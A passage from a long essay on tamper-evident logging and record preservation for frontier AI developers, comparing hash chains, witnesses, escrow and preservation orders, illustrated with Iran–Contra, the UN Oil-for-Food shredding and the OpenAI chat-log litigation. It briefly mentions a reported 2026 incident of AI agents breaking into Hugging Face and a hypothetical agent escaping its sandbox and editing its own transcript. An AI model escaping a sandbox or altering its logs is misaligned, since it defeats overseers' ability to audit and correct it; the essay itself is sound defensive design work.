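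Recording a typical event took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Every hundredth event took far longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the program had to build the tree and sign the batch. These figures come from artificial workloads, but the pattern was similar when the team replayed 38 events from real coding agents.

In the experiment, the chain missed changes to the last entry, but the tree caught them. Neither could detect a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each inspector, because each version is valid on its own. The system detected forks only when it compared the log with the published hashes.

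The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Those are fair concerns for a business that rents a model, but a frontier developer owns its models, and METR's investigators relied partly on the agents' reasoning to understand the July 2026 incident. A developer should therefore keep the reasoning in a restricted file and put its hash in the log.

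Kao's method turns each event into a fixed number of hashes. Kao measured 28 microseconds per event on one processor core, including a signature. The security proofs assume that nobody steals the signing key while the system is running. The design doesn't replace its keys, so someone who stole the signing key could forge entries from any date.

### When an entry is safely stored

A computer usually holds new data in memory for a short time before writing it to disk. If the power fails during that time, a log entry can disappear even though the program has reported the event as logged. This matters for AI safety tests because the event that crashes a machine may be the one investigators most want to see.

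Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, deals with this by issuing a signed receipt for each entry. The receipt shows whether the entry had been written to disk or was still waiting to be written. Someone who keeps the receipt can later require the company to produce the matching entry.

On an Apple M4 Pro computer running four tasks at once, waiting for the disk increased the typical request time from 142 microseconds to 16 milliseconds, about 113 times as long. The number of requests fell from about 27,000 a second to about 240. Running more tasks in parallel didn't help, because the system puts all entries in a single order and has to finish one before it starts the next.

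A billion entries would take about 48 days at 240 a second, or about ten hours at 27,000 a second. A developer can compromise by waiting for the disk only on important, rare entries, such as a release approval or the start of a test run, where nobody will notice a 16-millisecond delay. It can save routine entries in batches and accept that a crash may destroy the latest batch.

Beshane's system also stops completely if it fails to write an entry. Skipping that number and carrying on would be more convenient, but it would leave a gap where nothing had been deleted, like the unused numbers in the System IV index.

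Published speeds for such systems deserve some caution. Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard-AI because the first version's released prototype did not reproduce its reported performance. The figures below also come from different machines and kinds of entry, so they give a rough idea of how fast the systems run but can't be used to rank them.

| System | Typical time per entry | What the system does in that time | A limit its designers acknowledge |
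|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 22 microseconds | Adds the entry to a hash chain | Someone who controls the storage can recompute the chain |
| Kao | 28 microseconds | Computes a fixed set of hashes and signs them | A stolen key puts old entries at risk |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds | Adds the entry to a chain and a tree | Actions that bypass the recorder leave no entry |
| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | 142 microseconds | Writes the entry and signs a receipt | A crash can erase the entry |
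| Beshane, waiting for the disk | 16 milliseconds | Does the same and confirms storage | Someone can restore an older, valid copy of the whole log |

### False and missing entries

All these methods show whether a log has changed since it was written, but not whether it was true in the first place. Kelsey also warned, in the message that Travis H. quoted, that the method is useless if the machine is already untrustworthy when it makes an entry.

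In the invented test log from the previous section, the team excluded run 17 because the sandbox was "wrongly configured". If a tester made that up, a Merkle tree will preserve the false reason just as it would a true one. The entry is still useful because it commits the tester to one explanation on 4 May, before anyone knows what other evidence will emerge. Without it, the team could later choose whichever excuse best fitted the surviving evidence.

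False information can also enter a log without anyone lying. Beshane's prototype accepts whatever model name, user name and time the calling program supplies. A badly written testing program could run model 4.1 but report model 4.2, and still receive a valid signature. The program that loads the model should therefore compute the model's hash itself instead of copying a name from a settings file.

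Events that never reach the log are harder to deal with. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent finds a way to use a tool without going through the recorder, the log will have no entry and no gap to show that one is missing. As a partial remedy, they suggest that future versions run the program that controls the agent's tools on special hardware that can prove which software it is running. An auditor could then confirm that the company had not switched the recorder off. The hardware could not reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, so finding such actions requires comparing the log with other records.

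### North's altered memos

The memos Fawn Hall retyped are a good test of what a hash would add to paper evidence. Two of North's altered memos, dated 11 April and 1 May 1985, concerned the Contras' military operations, according to a file list at the Reagan Library.

The new letterhead exposed one of Hall's alterations by accident, but it could not show which words she had changed.

Suppose the clerk who entered the April memo in the System IV index on 12 April 1985 had also entered its SHA-256 hash (an anachronism, since SHA-256 dates from 2001). The altered memo would have had a different hash whatever paper Hall used. Anyone with access to the file and the index could have discovered the change in seconds, without a confession.

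The hash would also have helped the House investigators who in July 1987 had to inspect 11 original documents with the text covered up. If the index had included hashes, a cleared official could have hashed each document in front of the investigators to show them which ones had changed, without revealing any secret text.

A matching hash could have been as useful as a mismatch. Hall had carried unaltered copies out of the building, and investigators needed to know whether they contained the original wording. If a copy's hash had matched the April 1985 entry, investigators could have been confident that the copy's wording was original.

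But the hash could not have restored the original text if every copy had been shredded. Nor would it have shown who made the changes, or whether they were a cover-up or a corrected typing error. The clerk would also have had to hash an electronic file, because two scans of the same page differ slightly and so have different hashes.

The test also depends on who could edit the index. North could take documents out of the files, but James Radzimski ran System IV. If North had controlled the index too, he could have replaced the memo's hash along with the memo. A hash chain would have forced him to recompute every later entry, up to November 1986, but a computer could do that almost instantly. To detect the change, investigators would have needed a log head saved before it and held by someone North could not instruct.

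North could have openly filed the new text as a revision. The index would then have shown a memo from April 1985 with a revision dated 21 November 1986, the day he learned of the attorney general's inquiry. That would have been at least as suspicious as the letterhead. But if he had toned down the memo before he first filed it in April 1985, the hash would have matched.

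## Placing copies and proofs outside the developer's control

A developer that holds both its log and the signing key can rewrite the whole hash chain and sign the result. It can also keep two versions from the start. In the previous section's example, it could sign both the log of four test scores that ended in 637 and the altered one that ended in 367, then show one to its auditor and the other to a regulator. The auditor and regulator would find out only if they compared final hashes.

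To prevent this, someone else has to hold either a hash of the log or a copy of it. Suppose the transcript of run 17, the disputed sandbox escape, goes missing. If a regulator holds its hash, the company can't deny that the transcript existed or substitute a milder one, but the regulator needs a copy to recover the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that their own recorder has this limit. If the stored content disappears and nobody has a second copy, the published hash shows only that a log existed. But a copy exposes far more than a hash does, and the safeguards below differ mainly in how they handle that exposure.

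### Separate administrators and write-once storage

The easiest step is to divide the work inside the company. One team runs the tests, another runs the log storage, and neither can delete files on the other's machines. This prevents a lone engineer, or a model that has taken over a testing machine, from deleting the stored logs, and it reveals nothing to outsiders. Colleagues on the two teams can still collude, and an executive in charge of both can order the logs changed.

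Write-once storage blocks overwriting and deletion until a set date. Cloud companies typically offer a strict setting that nobody can override and a looser one that lets chosen administrators delete files early. Only the strict setting offers much protection against the developer itself, and even that has gaps. On Amazon's service, closing the account deletes the locked files. A developer that encrypted its files can also make them unreadable by destroying the key. And if it writes two versions of a log to two locked disks, it can later produce whichever one suits it.

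### What stockbrokers' records suggest

US stockbrokers have worked under a write-once rule since the 1990s. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or themselves) keep their records. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep daily records of trades for six years and business correspondence for three.

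Until 2023, a firm that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) also allows an ordinary system if the firm can recreate the original record and the system keeps an audit trail of every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible.

Firms had complained that they ran write-once archives only to satisfy the rule. The archives held static snapshots that were hard to search, while the business ran on live systems. The SEC acknowledged that its own staff also usually asked for data from the live systems, and requested the write-once copy only when they suspected alteration. But it refused to replace the rule with a general duty to have appropriate systems and controls. Whether controls are "appropriate" is much more open to argument than whether a system reproduces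 a deleted record, which an examiner can test.

The SEC designed the audit trail to match the protection of write-once storage. It probably does so against mistakes and ordinary employees, but not against someone who controls both the records and the trail. Stockbrokers' records can also be checked against those kept by the other party to each trade, while a safety test may leave no trace outside the company. An AI rule modelled on the 2022 amendment should therefore also require the developer to send its log heads to a witness.

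The rule requires an audit trail only for final records, not drafts. A firm may update its list of trades all day, for example, but needs an audit trail only for the finished daily record. Under a similar rule, the company in the sandbox example might have to protect the summary that reported one escape in 20 runs, but not the entries for the 22 runs it started. To cover those entries, the rule would have to name each run as a record in its own right.

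The amendment also lets firms name a senior executive to give regulators access to their records. Firms previously had to appoint an outsider who could download the records, and the rule changed because some firms saw this as a security risk. NCC Group, a security company, objected that the outsider gave regulators a way in if a firm refused to cooperate. Iran–Contra supports this objection, since Edwin Meese relied on John Poindexter to have the right documents ready.

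Cloud companies could not promise to hand over clients' records, because the clients often encrypted them and kept the keys. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, a cloud company may now promise instead to help regulators within its ability and not to obstruct them. A developer that stores its logs with a cloud company likewise gives up control of the disks, but outsiders may still be unable to read the logs without the developer's keys.

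### Timestamping services and witnesses

A timestamping service receives a hash, but not the content behind it, adds the time and signs both. Nakrani suggests regularly sending such a service the latest hash of a log, so that the log's owner can't secretly recompute the hash chain. If a company rewrites its May log in November, it can't obtain a May timestamp for the new version.

But a basic timestamping service will sign any hash it receives, and doesn't have to keep a list of them. A company that prepared two versions in May could get both stamped, then throw away the certificate for the version it no longer wanted.

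A witness can prevent this by storing each signed log head and countersigning the next one only if the developer supplies a consistency proof, which shows that the new log extends the old one. A witness that has countersigned 637 for the first four entries will refuse to countersign 367 for the same entries. If auditors accept only countersigned heads, the developer can't show them different versions without the witness's help. The witness also exposes an attack that Beshane leaves outside the scope of his prototype, restoring an older, valid copy of the whole log, because the old copy has fewer entries than the witness's latest stored head covers.

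A developer might bribe or pressure a witness, so it's better to have several. How many of them must countersign matters as much as how many there are. Suppose there are five witnesses and a head needs three countersignatures. One dishonest witness is then enough to support two versions. It signs both, and the developer sends one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two. If a head needs four countersignatures, the developer needs three dishonest witnesses. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required countersignatures, where *k* is more than half of *n*, it needs at least

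2*k* − *n*

dishonest ones. Requiring all five would be safest, but a single witness could then hold up the log by going offline. Honest witnesses can also catch the developer by comparing their heads with one another.

Witnesses never see the content of the entries, but a log head includes the number of entries. If that number usually rises by 200 an hour and then rises by 20,000 in the next, a witness may guess that the company has started a large test or is dealing with an incident. The company can hide the pattern by adding dummy entries.

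### Committing to secret content

Hashes can also leak content. In the Merkle tree example, the company proved that entry 3 recorded a score of 62 by supplying three other hashes. One of them, 170, was the hash of entry 4. An auditor who knows that scores run from 0 to 100 can hash all 101 possible scores, find that only 90 gives 170, and so learn entry 4's score.

SHA-256 doesn't solve this, because the auditor can still try every score. It makes the problem worse, since its hashes are long enough to identify a whole group of entries. Another of the three hashes covered entries 5 to 8 together, and four scores have 101⁴, or about 104 million, possible combinations, which a good graphics card can test in about a second. If the entries contained only scores, a proof about one would reveal the other seven. Real entries contain more, but times, version numbers and test results are often easy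 to guess. Beshane gives the same warning about his own system.

The solution, as with users' conversations, is to hash each entry together with a salt:

*c* = H(*s* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the content, *s* is a salt of 32 random bytes, and *c* is the commitment, the value that goes into the log. Nobody can test guesses about *m* without knowing *s*. When an auditor needs to see the entry, the company reveals *m* and *s*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The company can't claim that the score was 92, because it would have to find another salt that gives the same hash.

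Every entry needs a different salt. If they all shared one, revealing it for entry 3 would let the auditor test guesses about the contents of the others. The company also has to keep the salts as carefully as the content, because a commitment without its salt is almost useless as evidence. Holding both in escrow is one way to make sure they survive.

### Escrow and copies held by a regulator

In escrow, the developer encrypts its logs and deposits a copy with an independent agent, while someone else holds the key. Neither the agent nor the key holder can read the logs alone, but they can if they collude, and the agent and the developer can collude to destroy the copy. The developer can also divide the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, so that losing one doesn't make the archive unreadable.

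The agent can't tell an encrypted log from random data, so a dishonest company could deposit rubbish or supply the wrong key, and nobody might notice until an inquiry needed the logs. To catch this earlier, an auditor should choose a few days at random, have the files decrypted, and check them against the log heads that the witnesses hold.

Decrypting a whole archive to investigate three events would expose far too much. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate key for each entry from a key for its batch. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives only those three keys. This limit on disclosure depends on cooperation, because a court that orders the company to hand over a batch key can then open every entry in the batch. Deletion is also harder, because the company can recompute an entry's destroyed key as long as the batch key exists. That is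 a good reason to keep ordinary users' conversations out of escrow and to deposit mainly safety-test transcripts and the log itself.

A copy held by a regulator is the best protection against a developer hiding or destroying records, because investigators can start reading it without asking anyone's permission. It would also do the most harm if stolen. A regulator that stored every frontier developer's test transcripts would hold records of how to get round their safeguards, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. It could limit this risk by taking readable copies only for the most serious tests and incidents. Governments are also not always neutral, and Oliver North and John Poindexter were government officials when they destroyed their records.

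| Safeguard | What it detects or prevents | Content it preserves | Who could defeat it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate administrators | Tampering by one person or model | All of it | Two colleagues, or a manager above both | Nothing outside the company |
| Write-once storage | Changes to stored files | All of it, until the lock expires | Whoever chooses what to store or holds the key | File sizes, to a cloud company |
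| Timestamping service | Back-dating | None | A company that stamps two versions | When hashes arrive |
| Witnesses | Rewriting, shortening and split versions | None | The developer with enough witnesses | Number and timing of entries |
| Escrow | Deletion or alteration after deposit | All that the company deposits | The developer with the agent | File sizes; everything if agent and key holder collude |
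| Regulator's copy | Deletion or alteration after delivery | All that the company delivers | The developer with the regulator | Everything, to the regulator and anyone who hacks it |

A developer could reasonably start with separate administrators, write-once storage and several witnesses, which together cost little and reveal almost nothing. It should also put safety test records in escrow, because otherwise the company could still destroy the content of any record.

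### How long is the window for rewriting?

If the developer sends a log head to its witnesses every hour, on the hour, an entry made at 10:01 isn't covered until 11:00, so someone has 59 minutes to change it and recompute the chain without any witness noticing. This window is at most an hour, and it averages 30 minutes for entries made at random times.

The test log from earlier sections shows how the interval can matter. Run 17 succeeded at 10:30 on 3 May, and the team excluded it at 09:15 the next morning.

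| Heads sent | Longest window | Average window | Heads per year | When the witnesses' heads cover run 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 525,600 | 3 May, 10:31 |
| Every hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8,760 | 3 May, 11:00 |
| Every day, at midnight | 24 hours | 12 hours | 365 | Midnight at the end of 3 May |

With daily heads, the team would have had thirteen and a half hours to discuss the result and replace "succeeds" with "fails". With hourly heads, it would have had half an hour, which leaves little time for several people to arrange a cover-up. By the next morning, the result would have been fixed in all three cases, and the team could only have added a visible exclusion.

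If an AI agent breaks out of a sandbox and edits its own transcript within 40 seconds, even heads sent every minute may not reveal the change. For such tests, the machine should send each entry to a separate computer as soon as it is written, in addition to replacing its keys as described in the previous section. Sending heads every minute is still worthwhile because, at 200 bytes each, a year's worth would take up only about 105 megabytes.

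These figures hold only if every head arrives on time. If the connection fails at 10:30 and the next head arrives at 13:00, an entry made just after 10:00 has been open to change for almost three hours. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a company might delay a head on purpose, so someone has to watch for gaps. Witnesses should record arrival times by their own clocks and report a missing head within minutes.

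A transcript can be lost if someone deletes it before a copy reaches escrow. Suppose the developer sends out heads every hour but sends encrypted copies to escrow only at midnight. If someone deletes the transcript of run 17 at 14:00, an auditor can prove that it is missing, because the 11:00 head covers its hash, but can't recover the text, because no copy has left the company. For its most important tests, the developer should send the transcript to escrow when it logs the hash.

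### Public blockchains

A developer could also publish its log heads on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built such a system, argue that it helps most when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. Anyone who has the disclosed content and its proof can check it against the ledger, even if the developer has gone out of business. If the developer publishes two different heads for the same period, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

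The cost depends heavily on which network the developer uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing needed for 100 entries on a test network and estimated the fees from assumed prices. One entry would cost about $6.89 on the Ethereum blockchain, but only about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Sending a head every hour would cost roughly $60,000 a year on Ethereum or $20 on the cheaper network, while sending one every minute would cost about $3.6 million or $1,200. These figures are rough because fees fluctuate.

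Cheaper networks often depend on a single operator to put entries in order, and an outage there gives the developer more time to rewrite its records. Users also need to know in advance which account belongs to the developer, because otherwise the developer could publish a second version from another account. The ledger doesn't store the records' content or detect suspicious gaps. And if the developer publishes an unsalted hash of something guessable, it can never remove that hash.

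A developer that already has an auditor and a regulator can usually get the same protection more simply from a few witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test their system against either. A blockchain makes more sense when no witness is acceptable to everyone, such as when rival governments want to check each other's AI companies.

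### Testing the design on the White House tapes

The custodian of the backup tapes that defeated North's and Poindexter's deletions wasn't very independent. The White House Communications Agency made the tapes on behalf of the National Security Council (NSC) for disaster recovery, according to the US National Archives notice *Office of Presidential Libraries; Disposal of Presidential Records* (2015). The Los Angeles Times reported that the tapes were at the NSC. In the terms used above, the White House had separate administrators who held full copies, but no outside witness.

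That was enough because neither man ran the backups. But Poindexter headed the staff that the agency served, so until he resigned he might have been able to have the tapes erased, though there is no sign that he tried. A custodian outside the White House would not have been under his oversight.

Hashes alone would not have let investigators recover the deleted messages. Wallace (1998), in *Preserving the U.S. Government's White House Electronic Mail*, explains that the tapes and the live system gave investigators three snapshots from different dates. By comparing them, investigators could identify the messages that had disappeared and read them. A hash of each mailbox would have shown only that the mailbox had changed, which happens every day in normal use. Hashes of individual messages would have shown how many were missing, but neither kind of hash would have preserved the text of North's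 1985 note about the missile shipment.

The snapshots also had gaps between them, as log heads do. The system made backups every night and every week, but if someone wrote and deleted a message between two surviving snapshots, neither would contain it.

Backup tapes kept for two weeks would not have covered the whole Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July 2026, the tapes would have reached back only to 6 July, but the agents had begun using message boards in May. Outside copies therefore need to last long enough for people to discover what went wrong, which can take far longer than recovering from a computer failure.

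In later years, the survival of White House backup tapes depended heavily on someone deciding to keep them. In January 1989 the government planned to erase the remaining Reagan-era backups. According to Wallace, the National Security Archive learned of the plan by chance from a government employee and won a court order with less than 48 hours to spare. Nobody stepped in to save the tapes that might have been relevant to the CIA leak case of 2003. The Daily Herald's *White House recycling could mean e-mails lost* reports that the White House reused its backup tapes before October 2003, which may have erased messages from the period when presidential aides were discussing whether to tell journalists that Valerie Plame was a CIA officer. An escrow contract for AI logs should therefore set a minimum retention period and forbid the agent to delete anything sooner on the developer's instructions.

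## Stopping deletion when an inquiry begins: the Volcker Committee's finding

The White House backup tapes survived in November 1986 because someone chose to stop the routine that would have overwritten them. A preservation order from a court, a regulator or an organisation's own management requires people to stop deleting records relevant to an inquiry. The United Nations issued one in June 2004, after an inquiry into its Oil-for-Food Programme had begun, but shredding continued in the Secretary-General's office for another six months.

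### Three years of letters and memos

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, then under UN sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. After reports of corruption, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed Paul Volcker to lead an inquiry. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Second Interim Report* (2005) describes what happened to the files of Iqbal Riza, Annan's chief of staff.

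On 12 April 2004, Riza wrote to the heads of nine agencies that had run the programme in northern Iraq, asking them to preserve all their records of it. On 21 April the Security Council passed a resolution welcoming the inquiry. The next day Riza's assistant, worried about filing space, asked in writing for permission to shred his chronological files (letters and memos kept in date order) for 1997, 1998 and 1999. Riza wrote on her note, "Fine. Thanks. (A heavy task!)"

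On 1 June, Annan ordered all UN staff not to destroy any documents related to the programme, or let anyone else do so. The assistant kept shredding until the week of 7 December, about six months later. (The report gives more than seven months, but that is the time since Riza's approval.) She told the Committee that she and Riza had never discussed the job again. Riza said he did not know the shredding was still going on, and the Committee found no evidence to the contrary.

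The shredded files covered the months around December 1998, when the UN hired Cotecna, a Swiss company that employed Annan's son Kojo, to inspect goods entering Iraq. When a newspaper raised this in January 1999, Annan asked Riza to look into it. Riza passed the question to Joseph Connor, the UN's head of management, who replied the same day.

The Committee interviewed Riza on 20 December 2004 and repeated its requests for documents it expected to find in his chronological files. He did not mention the shredding. Two days later he telephoned to say that some documents could not be found because the files no longer existed, and he produced his assistant's note. The note records who asked for the shredding, who approved it, when, and for which years, but nobody had listed what the files contained.

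### Were the files only copies?

Riza's main defence was that the UN's central files already held the same papers. "Papers in 'chron' files are only extra copies," he wrote in an open letter quoted in *Annan's Former Deputy Says Shredded Files Were Copies* (Hoge, 2005).

The Committee tested this claim with documents about Cotecna. It found Riza's confidential note to Connor on his computer but not in the central records. Neither the signed nor the unsigned version of Connor's reply was in the central records either. The unsigned version had been in Riza's chronological files, and the Committee presumed the signed one had been too. Riza said the unsigned version should not have been in the central registry.

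The two versions of the reply also show how easily someone can mistake a document for a duplicate. The unsigned version wrongly stated that Kojo Annan had resigned from Cotecna on 9 October 1998, the day the UN invited bids for the contract. A clerk who compared only titles and dates could have kept the signed version and thrown away the one with the false statement.

Riza may well have been right that most of the files were duplicates, and three missing documents do not show otherwise. But the Committee found no sign that anyone had checked before the shredding, so it did not accept his claim that his office had destroyed nothing related to the programme.

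Riza also argued that anyone trying to hide evidence would have had the shredding finished quickly, rather than let it continue for over half a year. This is a reasonable point about his motives, and his written approval, which he kept and handed over, also fits carelessness better than a cover-up.

The Committee concluded that Riza had "acted imprudently" and against his own instructions of 12 April, and that he should have realised the files might matter to the inquiry. It did not find that he had meant to obstruct the inquiry. In April 2005, after consulting the UN's legal and personnel offices, Annan decided there were no grounds for disciplinary action, according to UN News' *Annan finds no grounds for disciplining former aide in Oil-for-Food probe*. Annan's spokesman said Riza had been careless but had not deliberately impeded the investigation, according to CBS News' *No Slap In Oil-For-Food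 File Shred*.

Annan's decision may have been right, but he had a personal interest in it. The same report had just criticised his 1999 response to the Cotecna story as inadequate, and some of the shredded files dated from that time. Someone with no stake in the inquiry should have decided whether to discipline Riza.

### A procedure for preservation orders

Someone outside the office under inquiry should be able to issue a preservation order. Riza's letters of 12 April went to other agencies and did not instruct his own staff. If the UN's lawyers or the Committee had frozen his office's files that day, a ban would already have been in place when his assistant made her request ten days later. The files would have been safe whether or not Riza connected her request with the inquiry, and he said he had not.

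At a frontier developer, the legal department, the head of safety and the outside auditor should each be able to issue an order to stop deletion alone, because an unnecessary order usually does little more than use extra storage. Lifting an order should require the agreement of two of them, including the auditor. Events such as a lawsuit, a letter from a regulator or a serious safety incident should trigger an order automatically.

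Whoever orders preservation should secure the records before warning the people who hold them. Meese's telephone calls in November 1986 gave North several hours to shred documents. In Riza's case, someone could have locked the filing cabinets or taken the files away on 12 April. In a computer system, an administrator can suspend deletion and copy the records before telling anyone else.

The wording of Annan's order also made it hard to follow. It covered documents "related to the oil-for-food programme", but Riza's files were arranged by date, so his assistant would have had to read three years of correspondence and judge the relevance of each page. An order to keep everything in the chief of staff's office from 1996 to 2003 would have covered more paper but been much easier to obey.

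An order must also cancel deletions that somebody has already approved. Riza approved the shredding in his office once, and it then continued without his attention, like a scheduled computer job. The order should therefore be addressed by name to every assistant, system administrator and contractor who handles the records, and each should have to answer the question: "Are you destroying anything now, or has anyone asked you to?"

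If Riza's assistant had answered that question on 1 June, she might have saved most of the files. The shredding lasted about 229 days, from 22 April to 7 December, and only 40 of them had passed by 1 June. Nobody recorded how fast she worked, but at a steady pace, more than four-fifths of the paper would have remained.

Nobody should destroy a supposed duplicate until someone has found the other copy, compared the two and recorded where the other one is. This check would have saved Riza's note to Connor and both versions of the reply, because the central records had no copies to compare them with. If checking three years of paper takes too long, the office should keep the paper. A program can compare the hashes of digital files in seconds, but it should also record where each copy was, because finding a memo in Riza's own files, rather than in a central archive, is evidence that he received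 it.

Finally, someone independent has to check that the deletion has stopped. Asking the head of the office isn't enough, since Riza said he didn't know the shredding had continued. An inspector who visited every month after 1 June would have had about six chances to notice files disappearing from the shelves.

None of this would reliably stop a determined person. Poindexter tore up the presidential finding on the day he learned of Meese's inquiry, so a preservation order issued the next morning would have come too late. Such orders work best against carelessness and automatic deletion, and protecting records from deliberate destruction requires the outside copies described in the previous section.

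### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

These steps are harder when the records contain other people's private conversations and software deletes them automatically, as happened in a copyright dispute over ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of those articles. OpenAI denies infringement and says that the training is fair use, which US copyright law permits. Users' chat logs are evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

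OpenAI stores these logs in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage, according to a motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). On 23 January 2024, the Times reminded OpenAI of its duty to preserve such records. A year later, the publishers asked the court for an order. At a hearing on 22 January 2025, the court refused to require OpenAI to keep everything. Instead, it asked whether the company could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous, according to Law360's *OpenAI*.

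On 13 May 2025, 503 days after the Times sued OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". A 30-day deletion cycle could have run almost 17 times in that period. A company's duty to preserve evidence doesn't depend on a court order, but the publishers and OpenAI disagreed about what that duty covered.

OpenAI objected to the order immediately. A court order of 16 May in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) summarises its arguments. The company said it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the comparatively few it had destroyed could not make much difference to the case. It also said the order disregarded users' privacy on the basis of speculation. The judge noted that the Times had explained from the start why the logs were relevant.

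The privacy objection is strong, because the users had no part in the lawsuit and some had deliberately deleted their chats. The argument from numbers is weaker. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs would understate how often it happened, and nobody could measure by how much from those logs alone.

OpenAI's duty to keep all new chats ended in September 2025. The company states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it restored users' control over their private chats.

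A random sample could have protected more people's privacy. Suppose users ask a company to delete a billion chats, and one in 100,000 of those chats reproduces a news article. If a court ordered the company to keep a random 1%, the sample of 10 million would contain about 100 such chats, usually between 90 and 110. That would be enough for a useful estimate of the overall rate, and the company could delete the other 990 million chats. A neutral party would have to choose the sample so that the company couldn't influence it. Sampling would be a poor way to investigate a single incident, though, because it would probably miss the relevant conversation.

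### Logs that went missing from the sample

The two sides eventually agreed on a sample, but of older chats and for a different purpose. The publishers wanted 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, telling the court that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025). In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand it over.

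OpenAI had already delivered a first version in December, after an AI tool made 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Redaction can therefore make a preserved record almost as useless as a deleted one, at least for a time. A preservation order should require the company to keep the unredacted original until the court has accepted the redacted copy.

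The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI also let more than a million of the selected conversations be deleted, in breach of the May order, and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, although their figures for the two groups come closer to 9%. They also say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

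Someone should have locked the sample as soon as it was selected. At the 10 kilobytes per conversation assumed earlier for short chats, 20 million conversations would take up 200 gigabytes and cost about $4 a month to store. Retrieving them would have cost more, because OpenAI had to extract them from compressed storage and remove personal details. But it could have suspended their deletion without retrieving them first.

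The publishers also accuse OpenAI of compressing tens of billions of chats while the lawsuit was under way, and of destroying billions more that users had deleted or chosen not to save. They say it also destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Compressing the chats did not destroy them, since the sample of 20 million came out of compressed storage, but they may be slow and expensive to search.

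OpenAI and the publishers also disagree about what the company could search. OpenAI told the court that it had no existing tool for finding the publishers' articles in a large set of logs. The publishers allege that it had already built search tools in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and had collected 78 million chats, with personal details removed, by June 2023. OpenAI replied in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect those chats since April 2025. If so, the publishers had access for a year without knowing what the files were. A preservation order should therefore require the company to list its collections of logs and its tools for searching them.

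### Allegations and findings

In July 2026, the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, have the jury told about the deletions, and order OpenAI to pay some of their legal costs.

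OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that the publishers had described events inaccurately and were objecting to practices that are routine in large lawsuits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

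The court's findings so far are narrower than the accusations. Judge Wang found that OpenAI's objections and its witness's answers had obstructed the first round of questioning about its logs, and she ordered a second round. At a hearing in February 2026 she said there was still an issue about "how and whether" the company had complied with her May 2025 order, but this was not a ruling that it had broken the order.

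OpenAI's own list of developments in the case includes court orders up to 6 October 2026 but no decision on the request for penalties. This is weak evidence that the court has not ruled on the request, because OpenAI can choose what to list. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, the court had not decided the central question of fair use.

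Each side has accused the other of losing evidence. In November 2024, the publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from a machine provided for inspecting training data. OpenAI replied that a settings change requested by the Times had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. A preservation order should bind both sides, and a neutral technician should make and log any changes to the machines they share.

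### The book datasets and Apple's allegation

Authors suing OpenAI in the same litigation have a separate complaint about training data. In July 2026 they planned to ask the court to rule on what the publishers' motion calls OpenAI's "destruction of books-related data". OpenAI has acknowledged deleting two datasets of books in 2022, before the authors sued, and said it was no longer using them.

A preservation order can't protect a dataset that has already been deleted. Whether OpenAI's deletion was improper may depend on whether it should already have expected a lawsuit in 2022, which is hard to judge years later. A fixed retention period for training data would have avoided the question.

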